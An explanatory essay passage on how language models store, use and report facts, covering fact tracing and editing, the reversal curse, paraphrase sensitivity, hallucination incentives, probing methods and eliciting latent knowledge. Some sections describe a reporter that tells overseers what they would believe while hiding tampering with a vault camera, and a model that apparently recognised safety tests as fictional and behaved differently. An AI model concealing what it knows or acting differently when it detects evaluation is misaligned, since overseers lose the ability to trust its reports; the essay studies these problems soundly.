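Suppose the training text includes the sentence "The Space Needle is in Seattle". After "in", the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave "Seattle", which is about 4.6 for a probability of 1% and about 0.1 for 90%. A training step on this sentence adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, making "Seattle" more likely. One step usually changes little, and training on other sentences changes the same weights in other ways, so a model is more likely to retain a fact that the text repeats often.

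After training, the weights make it likely that the words "The Space Needle is in" will produce activations that lead to "Seattle", but nobody can point to a weight that contains the sentence. A language model has separate activations for each token of the prompt, as Leela has for each square. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part processes each token's activations separately.

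### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing, a method for finding which activations matter when a model recalls a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, an early model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 factual statements in three ways.

1. They ran the model normally and saved all its activations.
2. They added random noise to the tokens that name the subject, such as "the Space Needle", which usually spoiled the answer.
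3. They repeated the noisy run, but restored the saved activations for one token at one layer, and measured how far the probability of the original answer recovered.

The noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 activations for the last token of the subject's name raised it by 8.7 points. At this token, the feed-forward parts contributed up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Meng and his coauthors inferred that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve properties of the subject once the model has processed the full name, and that attention in later layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

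They tested this idea by rewriting facts. They treated the weights $W$ of one feed-forward layer as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. The key is the pattern of activations that identifies the subject, and the value is the output that leads to the answer. To make the key $k_*$ return a new value $v_*$, they replaced $W$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

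Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes in proportion to $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$. The researchers calculated $C$ from the keys the model produces when it processes a sample of Wikipedia text, so that the edit would disturb other stored facts as little as possible.

They used this method to insert false facts and compared it with ordinary further training of one layer. The table gives the share of tests in which the edited model preferred the new answer, and the share in which it still preferred the right answer for similar subjects.

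| GPT-2 XL | New answer, same wording | New answer, other wordings | Right answer for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Further training of one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Direct edit | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After researchers edited the model to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, it also wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit had affected text that the researchers hadn't specified, but the claim about the vaccine was made up.

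Edits to a fact do not seem to work better in the layers where tracing suggests the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. For many of them, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that people usually edit. At layer 6, the usual choice, edits were no more successful for facts that tracing located there (the correlation was −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

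One reason may be that tracing had little variation in success to predict, since edits had an average success above 96% at every layer Hase and his coauthors tried except the last. But they got similar results with other measures of success, including whether the edit carried over to other wordings. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so.

A successful edit therefore shows that later layers can use a fact inserted at a certain point, but not that the model originally stored the fact there. Tracing is better evidence for the third condition because restoring the activations restores the answer. However, the random noise used in tracing puts the model in an unnatural state.

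### Using one fact to find another

A model could complete a sentence with the correct fact and be unable to do anything else with that fact. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, used one fact to retrieve another. To make the model's activations easier to interpret, they trained a replacement network that approximates those activations with 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept.

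When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the replacement network, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. With these changes, the model answered "Sacramento".

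So the activations carried the information that Dallas is in Texas, and a later step used it to find the capital. This meets the second condition more fully than a correct answer to "Which state is Dallas in?" would, because that answer only states the fact. The model also had a shortcut by which "Dallas" made the answer "Austin" more likely without the intermediate step of identifying Texas. Lindsey and his coauthors caution that they chose successful examples, and that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

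The same study examined why the model answers some questions and not others. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it couldn't find a definitive record of him. In a chat, a group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default. When the prompt names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known answer" features respond to the name and suppress the "can't answer" group. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

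The mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and the model declined to answer when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. The model therefore has information about which names it has encountered often, and this affects whether it answers, but familiarity with a name is only a rough guide to whether the model has a particular fact about the person. The explanation is also incomplete, since most interventions had to be very strong to have an effect, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan.

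### Facts in the prompt

A language model can also answer from information in the prompt. If the prompt includes a company's staff list, the model can say who runs the sales department, even though its weights contain nothing about the company. The model holds this information in its activations and loses it when the user starts a new conversation without the list. While the list is in the prompt, the model can meet all four conditions for such a fact. When people say that a model knows a fact, without mentioning a prompt, they usually mean that it can recall the fact from its weights.

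A model that uses information well should change its answer when the prompt changes which answer is correct. It should answer "Canberra" if asked for the capital of Australia, but "Melbourne" if the question is about 1920. In a story where the Space Needle has moved to Paris, "Paris" is a correct answer to where it stands. The answer should not change because the user writes informally or mentions the weather.

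Such faults do occur. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which formatting changes that left the meaning intact moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, and evidence that irrelevant clauses in mathematical problems can have large effects. The Manhattan tests can be used to separate this sensitivity from the kind a model should have. A model should treat two prompts alike if they ask the same thing against the same background, and differently if the correct answers differ.

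### The reversal curse

Anyone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also answer the question "Who was the first woman in space?" *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models often can't do this with facts they learn in training.

The researchers invented celebrities so that facts about them could not have been in any model's earlier training data. In one group of training sentences the name came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and in another the description came first. A third group contained facts in both orders, which might have helped the model learn that the order can vary. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. After training GPT-3 on these sentences, the researchers asked it new questions, some going from name to description and others from description to name.

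| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is partly due to the scoring, because reproducing a whole description exactly is harder than reproducing a name. The reverse results are clearer. When GPT-3 had learned a fact with the name first and then received the description, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training data. The output therefore showed no detectable trace of the fact, not even one too weak to determine the answer. Neither more training data nor a different family of models helped.

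Berglund and his coauthors also tested GPT-4 on 1,000 real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. They then took the 1,573 parent-child pairs it had identified and asked it to name each parent's celebrity child. It succeeded only 33% of the time, even though they counted it as right if any of ten attempts succeeded. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This comparison is less conclusive, because they used only pairs GPT-4 had already got right in one direction, and its makers may have trained it to avoid giving details about individuals. Llama models without such training showed the same asymmetry.

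The models can easily infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt, but they have difficulty recalling the reversed fact from their weights, probably because of how they are trained. A training step on "A is B" makes B more likely after A, but nothing in the loss rewards the model for making A more likely after B. Meng and his coauthors saw the same limitation in their edits, where each direction of a fact needed its own edit.

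Different training can reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. A new training method then raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) greatly improved performance on reversal tasks by training models on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping the words within names and other chosen phrases in their normal order. They argue that more text alone will not remove the problem, because most facts appear so rarely that even the whole internet will contain many of them in only one order.

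A model that gets better at answering in both directions may still store each direction as a separate fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models whose training had largely overcome the reversal curse. Success required training in which the model had to predict the missing name itself, and probes and comparisons of the activations suggested that the models stored the two directions as separate entries. Although "A is B" and "B is A" state the same fact for people, it is safer to say that these models know the answer to a particular question. GPT-4 may therefore know who Tom Cruise's mother is without knowing who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is.

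### Seven right answers out of ten

A model can also lose a fact when a question is reworded without reversing its direction. If a model answers correctly on seven of ten equivalent wordings, whether it passes depends on the test.

| Test | Result | Conclusion about the fact |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, chosen at random | Passes with a probability of 70% | Known or unknown, depending on the wording |
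| Majority of the ten answers | Passes | Known |
| All ten wordings | Fails | Not reliably known |
| At least one wording | Passes | Available in some form |

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines a question's accessibility as the share of equivalent wordings that a model answers correctly. If the accessibility is $A$ and a user tries $k$ wordings at random, the chance of at least one correct answer is $1-(1-A)^k$, and the chance that all are correct is $A^k$. With $A = 0.7$ and five wordings, the model has a 99.8% chance of being right at least once but only a 17% chance of being right every time. Testing ten wordings gives only a rough estimate of $A$, since seven correct answers are compatible with a true value anywhere between about 35% and 93%.

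None of the four tests is simply the correct one. Passing on at least one wording is weak evidence of knowledge when luck is likely. A model that guessed independently on ten versions of a question with four options would be right at least once 94% of the time. The all-wordings test is too strict if one of the ten is confusing, and reliability doesn't require perfection. The majority test seems a reasonable compromise, but it measures the model together with a program that asks ten times and counts the answers, whereas a person who asks once uses only the model. The Leela network differs from the full engine with search in a similar way.

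Which three wordings fail also matters. If they all use an old name for the same city, the model can know the fact when questions use the current name. If the failures follow no pattern, restricting the questions in any sensible way won't make the model reliable.

A model's average accuracy doesn't show how much its success on each question depends on the wording. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly in every wording has the same average as one that answers every question correctly in 70% of its wordings, but only the first has any facts that users can depend on. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models and found that accuracy usually changed by at most 5 percentage points between the original wording and its paraphrases. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the short factual questions in the benchmark SimpleQA correctly as originally worded and 37.4% on average over all wordings. But across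 the models and benchmarks, the result for the original wording differed from the majority result across wordings on up to 23% of questions.

The later study covered more than twenty models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the median model answered 55% of questions correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. On SimpleQA the share was 6%, mainly because most models got most questions wrong in every wording. Human reviewers who checked samples of the paraphrases agreed with the automatic check of their meaning in about 97% of cases, so changes in meaning probably explain few of the differences.

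Changing a question's wording can change whether a model answers correctly, and random variation doesn't explain the effect. Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, so even an identical question can get different answers. To measure this, Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven wordings of each question and collected five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 comparisons, changing the wording altered correctness more often than repeating it did. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 8B's answers disagreed in 6.6% of repeats and 17.2% of comparisons between wordings. A test that repeats one wording will therefore tend to overestimate how reliably a model recalls a fact.

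A change that barely affects average accuracy can also make a model's recall of facts less reliable. When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering the multiple-choice exam questions of MMLU, accuracy fell by only 3 points on average, but the share of questions they got right in every wording fell by 10.9 points. Most of the models in both studies are small or date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not hold for the largest models of 2026.

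### Calibration

A model that is sometimes wrong is more useful if it can indicate when. It is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A model can be calibrated without having knowledge. For example, if it gives each of the 365 days a probability of 1/365 of being someone's birthday, it is perfectly calibrated but has no information about the birthday.

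Evidence is mixed on whether language models' confidence matches their accuracy. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites research showing that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, but *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models systematically overestimate how often they are right. The stage of training may explain part of the difference. A chart from OpenAI shows that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after it had learned to predict text, but less closely after further training with rewards.

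### Why models guess

Hallucinations are confident, plausible but false statements by a language model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They argue that learning to predict text produces such errors even if the text contains no falsehoods. Any language model can serve as a test of truth, by accepting the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability and rejecting the rest. If the model rarely produced false statements, this test would work well. But no test can separate true from false birthdays for people whose birthdays weren't in the training text, so the model must sometimes produce false ones. Leaving out some correction terms, they prove that

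$$\text{rate of false statements} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{error rate of the test}.$$

For facts that follow no pattern, they derive a more concrete estimate. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate relies on Alan Turing's idea that when many items in a sample have turned up only once, many others probably haven't turned up at all.

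The result applies to calibrated models. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does a program that looks up answers in a fixed list and declines every other question. Kalai and his coauthors therefore reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, but such a proof does not settle whether a model could decline the questions it would get wrong.

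Further training could teach models to decline, but most benchmarks discourage it. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right improves the expected score. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability $p$ of being right then gains by answering only if

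$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, if } p > t.$$

With $t = 0.5$, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and a model that is 70% sure gains an average of 0.4 points by answering. With $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the same model loses an average of 2 points by answering.

This explains why training for high scores would produce models that guess, but it doesn't measure how many false answers the scoring causes. Human preferences may also contribute. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, and training on their ratings can reward a plausible invention over an admission of ignorance.

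Declining to answer affects the fourth condition because it changes which answers we count. Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. If it declines 50 of the 60 it would get wrong, 80% of its remaining answers are correct. It has gained no information about the subjects of the questions, and its score on an ordinary benchmark is still 40%. But the answers it still gives are much more reliable, because it now uses information about its own chances of being right.

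### The four conditions, fact by fact

The evidence supports different conclusions about different facts, even in similar models.

| Fact and model | Carried and usable | Guides the answer | Reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas is in Texas (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | Yes, a later step uses it to find the capital | Yes, replacing Texas with California changes the answer | Untested across many wordings |
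| Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother (GPT-4) | From his name, but apparently not from hers | Probably, though nobody intervened on the activations | Only in one direction at best |
| A fact answered correctly in seven of ten wordings | Probably, unless the right answers were guesses | In some wordings | Not if the failures follow no pattern |
| Kalai's birthday (DeepSeek-V3) | No sign of it in three attempts | No sign | No |

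For the fact about Dallas, the interventions give strong evidence on the first three conditions, but they covered only a few prompts. Tests across many wordings measure reliability well, but researchers can't tell from a correct answer alone whether the model used a stored fact, a clue in the question or a lucky guess. A model may also have a fact and still answer wrongly. To show that a model meets all four conditions for one fact, researchers would have to intervene on its activations across many wordings of the same question.

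Well-known facts will probably meet the conditions most often. According to Kalai and colleagues, large models seldom make mistakes about facts that their training text repeats often, such as Einstein's birthday. The same model may give a wrong birthday for an obscure person just as confidently. This raises the generality problem again, because the correct answer about Einstein comes from a reliable process if we count only answers about famous people, but from an unreliable one if we count all answers about birthdays. The narrower range is easier to defend if the model treats the two cases differently, for example by declining questions about unfamiliar names. Claude 3.5 Haiku did this for Michael Batkin, but its mistake about Karpathy's paper shows that it sometimes answers without having the relevant fact.

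## Information a language model has but does not report

Claude 3.5 Haiku answered without having the relevant fact when it named a paper that Andrej Karpathy didn't write. A model might also have a fact and give an answer that doesn't reflect it. Flint's inspector faced this problem with the robot vacuum. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and gave its best-known example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

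### The diamond and the camera

In their example, a computer-controlled vault protects a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the vault's many devices. A model is trained to predict, from the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, what the camera will record if the vault carries out those actions. People rate the predicted videos, and a search program chooses the actions whose predicted video looks best. Some plans might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The predicted videos for these plans look as good as the video of a safe diamond, so the search may choose one of these plans.

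Christiano and his coauthors suggest that the predictor "knows" about the tampering, because otherwise it couldn't predict the camera's images once they no longer show the room. To question the predictor, they imagine adding a reporter, a further set of layers that reads the predictor's internal state and answers in words. People would train the reporter on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly when they can't tell what happened.

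This training could produce two different kinds of reporter. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's own state into words. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond in that record and reports whether it is in the vault or in the thief's bag. A "human simulator" takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor and answers with what a person would conclude from them. The table shows how each would answer "Is the diamond still there?"

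| Scene | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is on its stand | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly takes it | No | No |
| A thief leaves a fake that no person could detect | No | Yes |

The training scenes are all like those in the first two rows, so the two reporters have the same loss. If people mistakenly include a scene like the last one and label it "yes", training will favour the human simulator. The COVID-19 classifier's training images had the same weakness, because images with the disease always came from different sources than images without it.

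Better labels expose some reporters that imitate a human observer, but not all of them. Somebody could secretly operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and supply the labels from their own knowledge of the trick. A reporter that imitated an ordinary observer would then make mistakes in training. One that imitated a more thorough person, who checks for every trick a human could think of, would make none, but it would still fail if the search found a trick that relies on physics no human understands.

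Another idea is to look for odd patterns in the answers. Suppose an action has a 49% chance of successful tampering, and the vault independently has a 1% chance of stopping the thief. The camera will then show a diamond about half the time. A person who doesn't understand the action thinks tampering and a real rescue are both very unlikely, so on seeing a diamond they consider the two equally probable. A human simulator will therefore report tampering in about 25% of cases and a rescue in another 25%, but almost never both. If the two reports were independent, they would coincide in about 6% of cases. The direct translator's answers don't have this pattern, so training could penalise the pattern. However, Christiano and colleagues describe how a reporter could adjust its answers to hide the pattern without becoming a translator, and they leave the general problem open.

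The claim that the predictor knows about the theft also needs support. A predictor might have learned that certain actions lead to pictures of a diamond without having any state that tracks the diamond's location, much as the Manhattan models gave correct turns without a consistent map. Christiano and colleagues consider knowledge most likely when a model correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event but answers that the event did not happen. One could therefore test the predictor on plans that would later expose the swap, such as one in which someone drops the fake and it shatters. If it predicts the shattering, its output depends on information about the fake.

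### Searching for truth without labels

People can't label the scenes that matter most, so it would help to find a model's information about truth without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* with a method called contrast-consistent search, which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

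The researchers wrote out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" ($x^+$) and once with "no" ($x^-$). They ran a language model on both texts and recorded its activations. To remove the obvious difference between the two, they subtracted the average activations for all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and did the same for "no". They then trained a simple probe $p$, which converts activations to a probability that the text is true, to minimise the average of

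$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\left(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\right)^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would make this term zero, so the second term penalises indecision, giving that probe a loss of 0.25. A probe that gave 0 to both texts would avoid the second penalty but have a loss of 1 from the first. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05. The formula doesn't determine which side is "true", since a probe that gave 1 to one text and 0 to the other in every pair would have the same loss if all its answers were swapped. The researchers reported accuracy for whichever reading was more accurate.

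On ten datasets, the probes answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for bias towards one of the two options, and probes trained with labels reached 83.7%. These averages cover five models and leave out a sixth, which had already been trained on most of the datasets. Burns and colleagues tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the same model was 82.1% without the misleading questions and 83.8% with them.

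Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the formula doesn't pick out truth, although it seems to offer what the vault's owner needs, a reading of the model's information that doesn't depend on its answers. A probe can satisfy the formula by tracking any feature that divides questions into two groups, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Suppose the probe gives $x^+$ a probability of 1 and $x^-$ a probability of 0 if the number is even, and the reverse if it is odd. Both terms are then zero for every question, so this probe scores as well as a perfect detector of truth.

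The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether training finds them. They asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, whether film reviews were positive, and randomly added "banana" or "shed" to each prompt. The accuracy of contrast-consistent search on the reviews fell to chance, 50%, and many of its probes learned to detect the added word perfectly. In another test, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion. Plots of the activations still showed some separation between positive and negative reviews, so the model hadn't lost that information, but the method had found a more prominent feature.

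A much simpler method, which finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most, works almost as well as contrast-consistent search. The logical formula therefore seems to contribute little, and contrast-consistent search seems to succeed when truth is the most prominent remaining difference between the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the prominence of truth as an implicit assumption of contrast-consistent search.

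Farquhar and colleagues expect that more sophisticated methods will also have trouble separating what a model knows from what a character it simulates knows. A model that predicts human writing needs information about what writers believe, and those beliefs are as logically consistent as the truth, or nearly so. A probe could read those beliefs instead of what the model knows, which would again make it a human simulator.

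### Answers a model recognises but does not produce

For facts that people can check, researchers can compare a model's inner information with its answers directly. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact by how well a score derived from the model ranks possible answers. If $\Omega$ is the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible incorrect answer $\tilde{a}$ to a question $q$, the degree of knowledge according to the score $S$ is the share of pairs it ranks correctly:

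$$K_q = \frac{\text{number of pairs in } \Omega \text{ with } S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})}{\text{number of pairs in } \Omega}.$$

A model has hidden knowledge if, over many facts, some score computed from its activations ranks correct answers above incorrect ones more often than every score computed from its output probabilities. The researchers compared three output scores with one simple probe of the activations. When they asked Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58, they compared two correct answers with four incorrect ones. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

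| Score | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Probability of producing the answer | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for the answer's length | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of "True" when asked whether the answer is correct | 5 of 8 |
| Probe on the activations | 8 of 8 |

A random ordering would put both correct answers at the top one time in 15, so this example alone is weak evidence. But the full study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe beat the best output score for every model and every type of question. Its average $K$ was 40% higher in relative terms. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

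Gekhman and colleagues also collected 1,000 of the model's answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though none of the model's 1,000 answers was correct. Using the probe to choose among the model's own answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

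Part of the gap may arise because the researchers trained the probe on about 2,000 similar questions with known answers, while the output scores received no training. They took care that the training questions didn't reveal the test answers, but the probe could still have learned in general how to interpret the model's signs of confidence. They also used only one wording per question, so the results don't show whether the information is still present when a question is reworded.

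The probe reads the activations that arise when the model processes the question together with a proposed answer, so it doesn't find the correct answer by itself. The study therefore measures recognition, as when a person can't recall an actor's name but picks it out of a list. Asking Llama whether an answer is correct brings out most of what the probe finds, so much of this recognition is available to the model itself.

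### Conditions for a belief

An accurate probe may not have found anything that counts as the model's view of a question. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements that an inner state should meet, each to some degree, to count as belief-like. The table compares these requirements with the conditions for informational knowledge.

| Requirement for belief | What it demands | Closest condition for informational knowledge |
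|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is usually right about settled facts that the model should have learned | Carries the information reliably |
| Coherence | It respects logic and doesn't change when a sentence is reworded | Reliability, in part |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works for all subjects | None |
| Use | The model uses the state in deciding what to output | Can use the information, and is guided by it |

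Each requirement rules out wrong candidates that could meet the others. Accuracy is not enough because many properties, such as being both true and easy to check online, coincide with truth in any practical set of test sentences. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that had been more than 80% accurate on common facts. The probes' accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% on sentences containing "not", even after some training on other negated sentences. Coherence is not enough either, because a probe could be tracking what most Westerners believe, which may be about as coherent as the truth.

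Uniformity has no counterpart among the four conditions because it has a different purpose. A model could mark true sentences about cities in one direction of its activations and true sentences about numbers in another, and use both marks well. Herrmann and Levinstein would count these as two schemes. They want uniformity partly because it would let people interpreting the model apply a probe to questions whose answers they don't know. That makes a uniform representation worth looking for, but its absence is a weak reason to deny that the model knows facts about cities.

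The two lists also concern different things. Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for an inner tag that marks sentences as true or false, which a model doesn't need in order to have informational knowledge of one fact. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, its activations for Texas led to "Austin", and the explanation of how it reached that answer doesn't involve marking "Dallas is in Texas" as true. A model could therefore know many facts even if researchers never found a general representation of truth.

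Use is the most important requirement for both lists, since a probe can meet the other three by reading a by-product that the model does not use. Contrast-consistent search and the hidden-knowledge study provide less evidence for it than for the other three, because their main results come from reading activations rather than changing them.

### Information available for report

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did change the activations, and found that much of what guides a model's output isn't in a form that the model can readily report. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For every token in its vocabulary, they looked for a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later in the text. To find these directions, they calculated how a small change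 in the activations $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ affects the last layer's activations at the same token or a later one, $t'$, and averaged over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The directions come from combining this average with the model's final step, which converts activations into scores for tokens. Averaging removes effects that are specific to one prompt and leaves a general tendency to make the model say a particular word, such as "spider", whenever the occasion arises. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens. Their term "J-space" refers to the part of the activations that a small number of these directions can account for, which makes up at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

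When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "soccer" just before the answer. After they replaced the soccer direction with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". Because the lens finds directions by their effect on words, some link between these directions and what the model reports is built into the method. To test whether the J-space has a special role, they split each concept's full activation pattern into the part inside the J-space, about 6–7% of its variation, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

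The J-space also affects reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider without naming it. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps succeeded in 70% of 50 prompts.

For other tasks, changing the J-space made no difference. In one typical experiment, the researchers gave the model passages in one language and replaced that language's direction with another's. In a second, they used passages with lines of a fixed width and replaced the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties.

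| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| State the width of the lines | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
| Continue the text and break the line | About the right place | The same place |

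When the model only had to break its lines, the researchers found no numbers with the lens. The model still broke the lines in roughly the right place, so information about the width must have guided its output without appearing in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the width, the number appeared in the J-space and the model could state it. A model can therefore use information that isn't currently available for report, and a question can make it available.

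The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could miss some reportable information. The researchers raise a similar doubt about an experiment in which swapping small numbers often failed. The model may compute with these numbers outside the J-space, or represent them inside it in a form the lens doesn't match.

In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised a test. Removing these representations could produce harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. This case is closer to the vault than any film review is, because unreported information about the situation seems to have affected the model's behaviour.

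The term "global workspace" comes from a theory in neuroscience that people can report and reason with information once it enters a shared store that many brain processes can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, contrasts the circuits that adjust a reader's posture with an image that comes to the reader's mind. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the work in relation to consciousness in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, but a model can have informational knowledge whether or not it has a conscious workspace.

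### When probed information belongs to the model

Suppose only an outside probe can extract a fact from a model's activations. The information is the model's own only if the model could act on it without new parts or further training, which is the same test that excluded the go-kart's hard drive. Acting on information doesn't require reporting it. By this standard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 can know how wide its lines are even when it only breaks them and doesn't report their width.

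A model's later layers could do the same simple computation as a probe if they had the right weights, but their weights are fixed, and researchers have to test whether those layers respond to what the probe reads. For the hidden answers, they could shift the activations along the probe's direction while the model evaluates a proposed answer, and check whether the evaluation changes. Until someone does this, the claim that a model "perfectly knows" an answer it never produces is too strong. The case for knowledge is much better for answers that the model itself ranks correctly when asked whether they are true.

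Asking a question doesn't add anything to a model, so information the model uses only when asked the right question still belongs to it. A probe that chooses among 1,000 answers is an added part, and the gain in accuracy belongs to the model and probe together, just as some winning moves belong to the Leela engine and not to its network. Further training is a harder case because it may connect information the model already had to its output or teach it something new. Researchers can partly separate these possibilities by training a model to answer one set of questions and testing it on unrelated facts not covered in training. If the model now states facts that it previously failed to produce, the information was probably there before, though the model may have had no way of using it until the training.

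In the vault example, the predictor can know that the diamond is gone, if that information shapes its predictions, while the reporter attached to it answers with what a person would believe. Anyone who says "the system" knows about the theft has to specify which part they mean. The vault's owner may not care whether the predictor knows, since a probe that reliably detected missing diamonds would be useful even if the predictor never used the information the probe read.

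## Whether a chatbot knows where a garden is: the dispute over full standing

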